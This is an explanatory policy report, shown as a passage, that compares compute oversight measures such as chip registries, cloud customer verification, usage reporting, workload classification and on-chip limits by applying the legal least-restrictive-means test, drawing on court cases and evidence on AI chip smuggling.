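# Comparing compute oversight measures by the least-restrictive-means test

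## Compute and the five ways of overseeing it

Compute means both the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and the chips that supply it. The most capable models need so much processing power that only a few companies can provide enough, and they do so from very large data centers. This makes compute an attractive way to oversee AI. Five kinds of measure come up repeatedly in proposals: registries that track chips, identity checks on customers who rent them through the cloud, reports of total usage, classification of workloads, and built-in limits on what the chips can do.

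Some of these measures reveal very little about the people and firms they cover, while others reveal a lot or take decisions away from them. They also differ in how much risk they remove, and a measure that helps catch chip smugglers may not help detect a secret training run. The measures therefore have to be compared separately for each oversight goal, by asking which one does enough while intruding least. Lawyers call a version of this question the least-restrictive-means test. There appears to be no published ranking of all five measures, so any comparison has to rely on separate evidence about each one.

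### Chips, data centres and clouds

The main processor in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit (CPU), suits routine tasks done one after another. AI models require enormous numbers of similar calculations that can run at the same time, so the industry uses specialised chips for them, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, though Google and Amazon also have their own AI chips. An AI chip is a package of parts. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the two main parts as logic dies, which perform the calculations, and memory, which sits beside the dies and supplies them with data.

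A data centre is a building that houses and runs large computer systems. The United States reportedly has more than 5,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, a briefing for Congress last updated in November 2026. Many do everyday work such as hosting websites and email, but a site that mainly serves AI may need tens of thousands of GPUs. Each advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data-centre CPU, so 20,000 of them at full load would draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. The industry therefore now describes the size of a site by its power supply. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average American households.

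Many users of data centres do not own one. Some companies build and run their own, while others rent space or equipment in a colocation centre, which a third party owns and operates, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* explains. A cloud provider rents out its machines over the internet, from a pool that many customers share. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) distinguishes this "public cloud" from two other sources of large-scale compute: private clusters, which a company uses for its own AI work or rents to another firm, and scientific supercomputers, which governments typically fund. "Public" here means that the service is open to many customers on demand, not that the state is involved.

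These categories overlap. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all the computing power they use.

The uses of compute fall broadly into training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training and inference tend to leave different traces. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, pointed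 out that a cluster of chips serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a cluster used for training typically reads data stored on site.

The same chips can be used for final training runs or for serving customers, and much of the work they do is neither. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to inference and half to research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

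### Why large-scale compute is observable

Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can oversee compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale development is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer, whereas algorithms can be emailed and datasets can be copied by anyone with enough storage. It is also quantifiable, since engineers can measure a chip's capabilities and how much it has been used. Finally, the supply chain runs through very few companies.

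More recent figures also show that supply is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and CNAS counts only three main producers of computer memory, down from more than 20 significant ones in the 1990s. Ownership of the finished chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The largest users are also easy to spot. According to its own disclosures, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, nearly ten times as much as two years earlier. Epoch AI notes that this would power around 1.5 million average American homes.

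A data centre's size does not reliably indicate its purpose, though. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty technical mechanisms, Ansari (2026) observes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Bills in the current US Congress set the threshold for an AI data centre at 20, 50 or 100 megawatts, and the Congressional Research Service suggests this variation is a sign that AI data centres may be hard to distinguish from traditional ones in law.

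Compute oversight would also largely miss risks from specialised models that need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. A specialised model trained with so little compute could be dangerous, and rules strict enough to catch it would also catch many harmless ones. Improvements in algorithms and hardware add to the problem by steadily lowering the compute and cost needed to reach any given level of ability. Heim and colleagues concluded that compute governance best suits risks from a small number of compute-intensive models.

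### From the factory to a running job

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC makes the logic dies by printing circuits onto silicon wafers and cutting the wafers up. A memory company, such as Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, supplies the stacks of memory. A packaging line then joins the dies and memory on a single base. Epoch AI tracks packaging, wafers and memory in its work on the supply chain. By the time it is packaged, a chip probably has a serial number. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, notes that most manufacturers of AI chips already issue them.

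Nvidia typically sells the chip to a partner, such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds it into a server, often with seven others. The server may pass through several distributors and resellers before it reaches the company that will use it. If the chip is subject to US export controls and leaves the country, it comes under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them. BIS has few inspectors abroad and relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report violations. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), those exporters know little about their own distribution networks and have little incentive to learn more.

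A chip registry covers this part of the path. It records which advanced chips exist, who holds them and where they are, but nothing about the work they do. Some proposals add location verification, which uses inspection, attestation or signal timing to check that a chip is where it is supposed to be.

Registry proposals differ in what they would cover. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked for a registry of any large aggregation of advanced chips within the United States. CNAS, concerned with chips abroad, proposed that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* also pairs registration with reports of transfers, and suggests that together they could help with export enforcement.

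Suppose the server ends up in a data centre owned by a cloud provider in Southeast Asia. An AI company in another country opens an account and asks for 2,000 GPUs for a month. The chip's registry entry would still be accurate, but it would not show who is using the chip. The Congressional Research Service describes reports that developers in countries under US export controls gained remote access to advanced GPUs through data centres elsewhere.

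Customer verification takes place before the work begins. It requires the provider to establish who its customers are, much as banks must, and people in the field often call it by the banking term "know your customer", or KYC. Ansari lists the information involved as the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose for the work.

Once a customer starts using the machines, the provider records such things as the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are connected. It does this for its own purposes, mainly billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) drew on this fact in *Governing Through the Cloud* to argue that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, largely with information they already had. Aggregate usage reporting uses the same records. After the compute has been used, the provider reports its customers' total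 usage without naming them or describing their work. A government might use these totals to follow national trends in compute, which Heim and colleagues mention as one purpose of record keeping.

Workload classification infers what kind of job a chip is doing while the job is running. Software compares telemetry, such as power draw, network traffic, and processor and memory use, with the patterns of known jobs and produces a label, such as "training". This does not require reading the customer's code or data. At present, a provider would need direct access to both to answer more detailed questions, such as what data a model has learned from.

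On-chip enforcement uses functions in the chip, or in its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), to limit, license or stop the chip's use. In one design, the chip counts the operations it performs and halts when it reaches a set maximum. Another idea is to restrict how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed, which would make it hard to assemble a cluster large enough for a major training run. A chip that only reports its count to an outsider is a meter rather than a form of enforcement, because the count can't stop the work.

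### Who carries the burden

One firm often has to carry out a measure that exposes another firm's affairs. The table lists, for each measure in its usual form, the firm that carries it out and the firm whose affairs it exposes.

| Measure | Who has to do something | Whose information or freedom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chip makers, exporters, resellers and owners | Anyone who holds covered chips |
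| Customer verification | Cloud providers, and customers who must supply details | Customers large enough to fall under the rule |
| Aggregate usage reporting | Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Mainly the firms that report |
| Workload classification | Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Every customer whose jobs supply telemetry |
| On-chip enforcement | Chip makers, and owners who need a licence | Anyone who runs work on the chip |

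The division of roles is less neat in practice. The operator of a colocation centre may know a lot about how much electricity a tenant's machines use but almost nothing about what the machines do, so it could help with some measures and not others. An AI developer that belongs to a company with its own data centres, as Google DeepMind does, is not a cloud customer in the ordinary sense. Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape the rules by treating its usage as internal.

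Most of these measures are aimed at AI developers, who have commercial reasons to worry because a competitor could learn a good deal from the timing and size of a training run. But many others use the same machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest serves everyone else, from other technology companies to academic researchers, and in a public cloud their data sits on the same pool of machines. People who use AI products also have data there. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and their questions run as inference jobs on rented chips.

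Heim and colleagues acknowledged that giving more parties access to information about compute raises the chance of leaks. They proposed leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of scope and applying identity checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute, which they thought would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That exemption is fairly easy to write for an identity check, because the provider knows the size of an order before filling it. It is harder for workload classification, which has to collect data from a job before anyone can tell that it was harmless. It is harder still for a limit built into a chip, because the limit remains when the first owner sells the chip and applies to whoever uses it next.

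## The least-restrictive-means test and how to score measures by it

Whether a burden on harmless users is justified depends partly on whether a lighter measure would have worked. Courts have asked that question for decades, mostly in cases about speech, religion and privacy, and have a fairly orderly way of answering it. But they disagree about how well the lighter measure has to work, and the standard they choose can determine which measure ranks best.

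### The four steps of proportionality

Courts in Canada and across Europe use a test called proportionality to decide whether a government may limit a right. The government must first have a legitimate aim. Its measure must be suitable, meaning that it can plausibly help to achieve that aim, and necessary, meaning that a less restrictive measure would not achieve it. Finally, the court weighs the measure's benefits against its harms. The necessity step is the least-restrictive-means test, which Canadian judges call minimal impairment.

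The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), a dispute over driver's licences, shows how the steps work. Alberta had put photographs on licences since 1974 but exempted people who objected on religious grounds. In 2003 it ended the exemption so that every driver's face would go into a facial recognition database. Members of a Hutterite farming colony, who believe the Second Commandment forbids them to pose willingly for photographs, challenged the rule.

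The court accepted the province's aim of protecting the licensing system from identity thieves. The province easily showed suitability, because it needed only a reasonable basis for supposing that the photographs might help. Most of the argument was about necessity. The province had offered licences with no visible photograph if it could keep one in its database. The colony wanted no photograph at all, and proposed a stamp saying that the licence was not valid for identification. The majority rejected this because a thief could still assume the holder's identity and make a fake licence, and officials would have no stored photograph to check it against. It then found that the security benefits outweighed the burden on the colony, which would have to find other transport.

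The vote was four to three. Justice Abella, dissenting, thought the benefits were slight. The exemption had lasted 29 years without evidence of harm. Only about 250 Hutterites might want to drive, while more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so were already missing from the database.

The final weighing matters because even the mildest measure that works can do more harm than its benefits justify. Courts rarely rely on this step. The majority reported constitutional scholar Peter Hogg's view that it is redundant, since he could find no case decided on that basis. With compute, it would matter most if the only adequate measure for some goal were also very intrusive.

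The Court of Justice of the European Union followed a similar sequence in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover what people said or wrote. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. It struck the directive down at the necessity step because the duty covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and did not adequately limit the authorities' access to the records.

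### When American courts do not ask

U.S. courts require the least restrictive means only in some cases. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out three levels of review for laws that affect speech. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content, and it requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that are content-neutral or burden speech only incidentally. These laws must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, which lawyers call narrow tailoring. Laws that affect no fundamental right need only a conceivable rational basis.

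Two cases about online pornography show how much the outcome depends on the level of review. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) concerned a federal law under which operators of commercial websites faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. Operators had a defense if they had checked visitors' ages, for example with a credit card. The challengers argued that filtering software on home computers would restrict adults less. Filters might also work better, since they can block foreign sites and one witness estimated that 40 per cent of the material came from abroad. Applying strict scrutiny, the court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective.

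*Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires many pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. The challengers again proposed filters. This time the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the age check burdened adults only incidentally. It upheld the law and said it would have done so even if the alternatives were equally or more effective. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the law might well have passed strict scrutiny, but that the court should have applied that test.

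Narrow tailoring still has some force. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people out of 35-foot zones around abortion clinics. The state said it had tried other approaches and they had failed, but it could not name a single prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. The Court explained that a government must show that measures burdening much less speech would fail, not just that its chosen route is easier.

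Someone might cite the small number of BIS inspectors abroad as a reason to build location checks or locks into chips. Under the standard in *McCullen*, that shortage would suggest that the government had not seriously tried inspections, but it wouldn't show that inspections don't work.

Most compute measures would probably never face strict scrutiny in an American court. A duty to register chip sales, for instance, regulates commerce and has little to do with speech. A measure could therefore fail the least-restrictive-means test and still be lawful in the United States. Applying the test to all five measures is a policy choice, and it holds governments to a higher standard than American judges usually would.

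### Equally effective, or effective enough

On the stricter reading of necessity, a less restrictive measure counts as an alternative only if it works at least as well as the government's preferred one. *Ashcroft* uses this wording, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a legal blog post published the day after the decision, gives this point as the reason the law failed. On the looser reading, the alternative only has to work well enough. The Supreme Court of Canada endorsed this reading in the Alberta case, saying that an alternative need not meet the objective to exactly the same degree if it does so "in a real and substantial manner".

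Suppose a government wants to recover smuggled chips and could either inspect a sample of registered chips or require every chip to report its location continuously. To use invented numbers, suppose inspections would lead to the recovery of 54 out of every 100 smuggled chips, and location reports 63. On the stricter reading, inspections are not a valid alternative because they would recover fewer chips, so continuous reports are necessary. On the looser reading, both options qualify if the government has decided that recovering 50 chips in 100 is enough. The test then requires inspections, provided they are less intrusive.

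To state the looser reading formally for a given goal, let R(m) be the risk reduction that measure m achieves, I(m) its intrusion, and t the threshold the government has set.

- A measure is adequate if R(m) ≥ t.
- Among the adequate measures, choose the one with the lowest I(m).

The stricter reading is the special case in which t equals R(p), where p is the measure the government has proposed. A government that proposes a more powerful measure therefore raises the threshold that every alternative must meet. This is a good reason to prefer the looser reading when comparing several measures, none of which is the obvious starting point.

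Courts can endorse the looser reading and still apply something close to the stricter one. In the Alberta case, the colony argued that few people would ask for an exemption and that the added risk would be small. The majority replied that the colony was conceding some increase in risk, so the argument did not help at the necessity step. Justice LeBel, in dissent, would have allowed an alternative that achieved the province's objective less completely. He also thought judges should consider how far a government ought to pursue its goal.

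The formula does not define what counts as a measure. Combinations should count, because a registry with occasional inspections may do something that neither could do alone. Better enforcement of existing law, the main alternative in *McCullen*, should also count. The measure must also be available. *Ashcroft* refers to "available, effective alternatives", and a chip feature that exists only in a research paper is not yet available.

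The result of the test can change as the available alternatives change. The court sent *Ashcroft* back for trial partly because the lower court's findings about the internet were five years old. In roughly that time, the number of internet hosts, or connected computers, had grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. AI hardware has also been changing quickly, so the least restrictive adequate measure this year may not be the least restrictive next year.

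The threshold is mostly a political choice, and it should depend on the harm. Recovering half of all smuggled chips might slow a foreign buyer considerably, but detecting half of all secret training runs would be much less reassuring if a single run could produce a dangerous model. If no available measure reaches the threshold, the government has to openly lower its goal, develop a better measure, or accept that none of its options passes the test.

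### Measuring intrusion

The concerns raised in the court rulings and the proposals for compute governance can be sorted into six scales of intrusion, although none of these sources provides a ready-made scale.

| Scale | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | The fact that a chip exists | The code, data or model on the chip |
| Number of people covered | A few firms with very large clusters | Everyone who uses the hardware |
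| Who receives the data | A party that already has it | Several agencies, foreign governments or the public |
| Power to stop work | None | Automatic shut-off with no appeal |
| Reversibility | A duty that ends when the rule ends | A permanent hardware limit, or a leak of trade secrets |
| New security risk | No new database or means of access | A central database, or a way around encryption |

The kind of information has five levels, from least to most intrusive: existence, identity, quantity, behaviour and content. A regulator might learn that a cluster exists, who rents it, how many chip-hours they use, what sort of job they are running, and what is in the job. The order is approximate, because a developer worried about competitors might mind a report of its total usage more than a report of its name.

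Descriptions such as "limited information" can hide large differences on this scale. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recommended that firmware collect only critical information and not training data. Their examples of critical information were whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold, and snapshots of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The first is a yes-or-no fact about the amount of compute used, but the weights are the model itself and, for most developers, among the most valuable things on the machine.

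Bernabei and colleagues also asked who would act as verifiers, why anyone should trust them, and how they would keep the information secure. Those questions concern the recipient and the security risk, which can matter even when the information is fairly mundane. If a cloud provider sends copies of its billing records to a regulator, the kind of information is the same, but a new party holds it and an intruder has a second place to look. According to the article, companies would resist on-chip checks even if those checks revealed nothing private, because sharing information with a government can weaken customers' trust in a system's security.

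A measure's power to stop work is separate from how much information it reveals. A chip that halts after a fixed number of operations may reveal nothing to anyone, but an error in its counter could end a legitimate job. Reversibility depends on both the rule and the hardware. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but repealing a rule that requires a physical limit would not necessarily remove that limit from chips already in use. Repeal also can't restore the secrecy of a trade secret that a competitor has already read.

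### Metadata and content

The sharpest legal distinction on the information scale is between content and metadata (records about a communication or a computing job). Lu (2025) applied American constitutional law to this distinction in *Compute Monitoring*, a student Note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. No court has yet ruled on a compute-monitoring law, so her conclusions are predictions based on other kinds of cases.

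The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that someone voluntarily gives to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a caller dials, which the phone company records for its own business, and distinguished them from the conversation. Several appeals courts have since treated internet addresses the same way. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment would probably not cover the amount of compute a customer buys, usage logs, and similar records. Encrypted data in the cloud would probably remain protected.

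Lu's argument about encrypted data starts with the protections that cloud companies offer. Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own encryption keys, and Google encrypts stored content by default. All three offer confidential computing, which shields data from the provider even during processing. Lu compares a customer who uses these tools to someone who locks a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Other scholars reply that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can work out a good key through cleverness or learning. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, though Lu thinks its later decisions on mobile phones favour protection.

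Providers might try to avoid the problem by getting customers' consent in their terms of service. Courts disagree about whether customers who click "agree" give up their Fourth Amendment rights. Lu doubts the three large providers' terms would be enough, because they say customers keep control of their data and none states that the company will monitor content for the police.

Who conducts the search also matters, because the Fourth Amendment restricts governments and does not bind a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, where federal law requires platforms to report what they find but does not require them to search. Appeals courts have held that this reporting duty does not make a company a government agent. For the same reason, a rule requiring cloud providers to report training runs they already know about would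 probably comply with the Fourth Amendment, but a rule requiring them to search customers' data might not.

Automated detection is harder to score. Appeals courts are split on whether officials may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. The same question could arise if software flagged a computing job as suspicious and officials then asked to see the underlying data.

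A duty to report raises First Amendment questions because it compels speech. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. Lu expects that reporting when a training run took place and how much compute it used would qualify. A court might apply stricter review to a duty to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because the provider would have to interpret what counts as malicious and guess what the model can do. This suggests that reports should ask providers for measurements and leave the conclusions to the regulator.

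Lu objects most strongly to rules that would force providers to break their own encryption. The closest precedent is the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never decided whether the order would have been compelled speech. Lu argues that a general duty to build such backdoors would be unconstitutional. In her view, encryption code expresses a provider's public commitment to privacy, and a backdoor for all customers is far too broad when only a few might be training dangerous models. Those few could also get around it by encrypting their data themselves or splitting up their work.

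This part of her argument is less secure than the part about usage records. Some scholars think purely functional code is not speech for constitutional purposes, and courts have distinguished functional code from expressive code. If a court accepted the scholars' view, strict scrutiny might not apply, and the government would then not have to show that a backdoor was the least restrictive means.

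Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage and transaction records, but acknowledges that compute governance may be less useful the less information regulators receive. Policymakers have to choose between what is easy to measure and what best indicates danger. She hopes privacy-preserving hardware can ease this trade-off by letting regulators check one fact about a job without seeing the rest.

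The legal line also leaves a gap in the middle of the information scale, because telemetry is technically metadata, but workload classification uses it to infer what a customer is doing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records, even though phone companies hold them and they contain no conversations. The European court observed in *Digital Rights Ireland* that records without content can reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. A data centre is less private than someone's daily movements, and neither case settles how courts would treat its telemetry. Still, both cases are a good reason to score behaviour separately from quantity, and not to assume that everything short of content is harmless.

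### Measuring risk reduction

Risk reduction has three parts. Coverage is the share of the risk that falls within a measure's reach. Detection is the share of covered cases that the measure finds. Response is the share of detected cases in which someone acts in time to prevent the harm. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the whole:

risk reduction = coverage × detection × response

The hypothetical smuggling example used this formula. Suppose 80 of every 100 smuggled chips are in the registry. Inspections find three-quarters of those, or 60, and the authorities recover nine-tenths of the chips found, or 54 (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54). Continuous location reports find 70 of the same 80 chips, so at the same recovery rate the authorities would recover 63.

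When one step in this chain is weak, improving the others can make little difference. If the authorities recovered only half the chips they found, inspections would achieve 30 and location reports 35, both below the threshold of 50. Even perfect detection would achieve only 40, so a government would do better to spend money on investigators than to demand more information from chip owners. Making this easy to see is probably the formula's main advantage over a single score for "effectiveness".

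Counting cases can be misleading when some are much worse than others. If the 20 chips outside the registry belong to the best-funded smuggler, coverage is 80 per cent by number but much lower by risk. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since a smuggler who gives up because of the registry never appears among the detected cases. Evasion, by contrast, makes a measure less effective, because smugglers who learn how inspections work may move their chips beforehand. Anyone estimating detection rates should therefore assume that the people under scrutiny know about the measure and will adapt.

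A measure that blocks work automatically must be interpreted slightly differently, because detection and response happen almost together when a chip detects a prohibited use and stops. The response rate might be close to 100 per cent, but coverage would start near zero if only new chips had the feature.

### Dominance and partial rankings

Some measures can be compared without weighing one scale against another. One measure dominates another if it is no worse on any scale and better on at least one. Suppose a government uses a report to track national totals of compute, and two versions of the report are identical except that one lists customers' names. The names add nothing to the totals, so the version without them dominates, and the government can choose it without deciding how much privacy is worth.

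Only the six intrusion scales matter when comparing measures that reach the threshold. Reducing risk by more than the goal requires earns no extra credit, so a measure that does so can still rank below a less intrusive one.

Most real pairs will be harder to compare. Suppose that measure A sends the identities of large customers to several government agencies, while measure B infers what kind of job each customer is running but keeps the results with the cloud provider. A reveals less sensitive information, but B shares its information with fewer people, so neither dominates. The ranking is therefore partial, meaning that some measures cannot be ranked against each other.

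Weighting the scales makes it possible to rank all the measures, but the choice of weights can determine which one ranks as less intrusive. In another hypothetical example, measures A and B are scored from 0 to 4 on the two scales where they differ. A gets 1 for the kind of information and 3 for recipients, while B gets 3 and 0. With equal weights, A totals 4 and B totals 3, so B is less intrusive. If the kind of information counts double, A totals 5 and B totals 6, and the order reverses.

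Adding the scores also assumes that each step on a scale is the same size, which is doubtful. The step from behaviour to content is probably much larger than the step from existence to identity. Totals are more useful for checking whether a result holds under different weights. If one measure wins under every reasonable set of weights, the exact weights hardly matter. If the winner changes with the weights, the result is best reported as a tie, with a note of which weights favour which measure.

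### Objections to scoring

Some of these harms may have no common unit. It is hard to say, for example, how many leaks of trade secrets would equal a wrongful shutdown or a loss of privacy for thousands of small customers. Dominance avoids this problem where it applies, because it never trades one harm against another. Elsewhere the objection is largely correct, and weights only record somebody's judgement of how the harms compare. Writing that judgement down can still be useful, because a government that chooses between two measures has made it anyway, and other people can then dispute it.

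The effectiveness numbers may also be guesses. A commission created by Congress scored the effectiveness of ways to protect children online, giving 7.4 to filters on servers, 6.5 to filters on users' computers, 5.9 to independent adult-ID checks and 5.5 to credit card checks. In *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited these scores as confirmation that filters might work better. But the trial court had received no evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little, so the evidence did not support scores precise to a tenth of a point.

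Ranges show uncertainty that single figures hide. In the smuggling example, suppose inspections would find between 60 and 85 per cent of the registered chips. The overall estimate is then about 43 to 61 chips recovered in every 100, which spans the threshold. Without a trial or better data, no one could say whether inspections were adequate.

A burden of proof can settle such cases, and in *Ashcroft* the government bore it. This makes sense for speech, where judges worry more about needless restrictions. It is less obviously right for a risk that might be severe and irreversible, because missing evidence would always favour the lighter measure. The Canadian court deferred more to the province on a complex social problem. One compromise is to start with the lighter measure, collect evidence on its performance and set a date for review, though this only works if an early failure would be tolerable.

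Finally, a government can choose its goal to fit the measure it already wants. The judges in the Alberta case disagreed about how to define the goal. If it was to reduce identity theft across the province, photographs of about 250 more people would hardly matter when 700,000 others were missing from the database. But any exemption would leave a gap if the goal was to protect the licensing system itself. The majority chose this narrower goal and rejected the colony's alternative. A government could define the goal of compute oversight in the same way. If the goal is "to know where every advanced chip is at all times", continuous location reports pass the test by definition, whereas several measures could meet the goal of "recovering most smuggled chips within six months".

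The Supreme Court of Canada warned against accepting a goal so strict that no alternative could meet it. The best protection against this is to define the goal before looking at the measures, and to describe the harm it should reduce without naming a technology. The threshold needs the same care, because setting it just above what the lighter measure can achieve has much the same effect as rewriting the goal. Comparing the measures at several thresholds would expose this, since the preferred measure would win only at the threshold its supporters picked.

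## Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry has the fairly narrow goal of finding advanced chips that have gone to buyers or countries that export rules forbid. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers can make a lot of money by evading those restrictions. Whether a registry would help depends on how smugglers work and whether anyone verifies its entries.

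### How chips go missing

Much of the public evidence on chip smuggling comes from journalists. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collects several of their findings. The *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. The *New York Times* found vendors at a Shenzhen market openly selling the H100, an export-controlled Nvidia chip. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

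At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, enough for about 3,000 servers. This rough figure covers one period and gives little idea of the total. But hardly anyone now disputes that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

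Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual method of smuggling chips into China to Transformer. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

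The first sale therefore often looks lawful, and the crime happens after the exporter has finished its paperwork. A registry that recorded only exports would list those chips as being in Malaysia indefinitely.

### Following a chip on paper

A useful registry has to track each chip until someone destroys it. The chip's designer would start the record by entering the serial number, the model and the first buyer. The company that builds the server would then record which chips went into which machine. After that, the seller and the buyer would both have to report every sale. If only the seller reported, it could invent a buyer to hide where the chips went.

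An owner that moves a server between two of its own sites would update the location but not the owner. Lost or stolen chips would stay in the registry as open entries, so that their serial numbers would raise an alert if they later turned up for repair. A holder could easily hide a sale by falsely reporting a chip as scrapped, so the registry would need some proof, such as a recycler's certificate or the return of the dead part to its maker.

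These entries allow a simple check on each holder:

chips it should have = chips received − chips passed on − chips lost − chips scrapped

Suppose a cloud company has received 2,000 chips, sold 300, reported 4 stolen and scrapped 96. It should have 1,600. If an inspector finds 1,520, the company has to explain what happened to the other 80.

Who can search the registry matters almost as much as what it contains. Competitors could use a complete list of chips and addresses to see how much computing power each AI developer has, and thieves could use it to find the chips. BIS would need to see full entries to investigate a case. A distributor considering a new customer may need only a yes-or-no answer on whether any of that customer's chips are unaccounted for, and a repair shop may need only to check one serial number. Limiting most users to such narrow questions would make the registry less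 intrusive without making it much less useful.

A chip registry doesn't stop a shell company from filing false reports. The company can confirm that it received 1,000 chips, give a real address and sell the chips the next day. Someone has to check that the chips are where the registry lists them. The main options are to visit the site, rely on a signed statement from the holder, or time a signal to the chip to estimate its distance.

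### Visits and signed statements

An inspector can catch a large diversion by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 chips and 50 are missing. Each randomly chosen serial number has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a chip that is still there. If the inspector checks 60 serial numbers, the chance that all 60 chips are there is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5 per cent, so the inspector has roughly a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

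Small thefts are much harder to find. If only 10 chips were missing from a site with 10,000, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 to have the same chance of noticing. Visits are therefore better at catching the large shipments that Grunewald described than the handfuls. A shell company would also easily fail a visit, since there may be nothing at its address. But an inspector who arrives six months after the chips were moved will learn only that they are gone.

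In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. With enough warning, a company could move incriminating items off site. It could also borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones, although checking serial numbers would make that harder. The objection is sound, but the word "periodic" still allows regulators to choose irregular dates.

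A signed statement from the holder is cheaper and reveals less. The company counts its own chips and certifies that they are all there, whereas in remote attestation the hardware signs the statement. A smuggler will sign a false statement, so these statements are useful mainly when they come from large companies that have a lot to lose by lying and that control their machines from delivery to disposal.

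### Timing a signal

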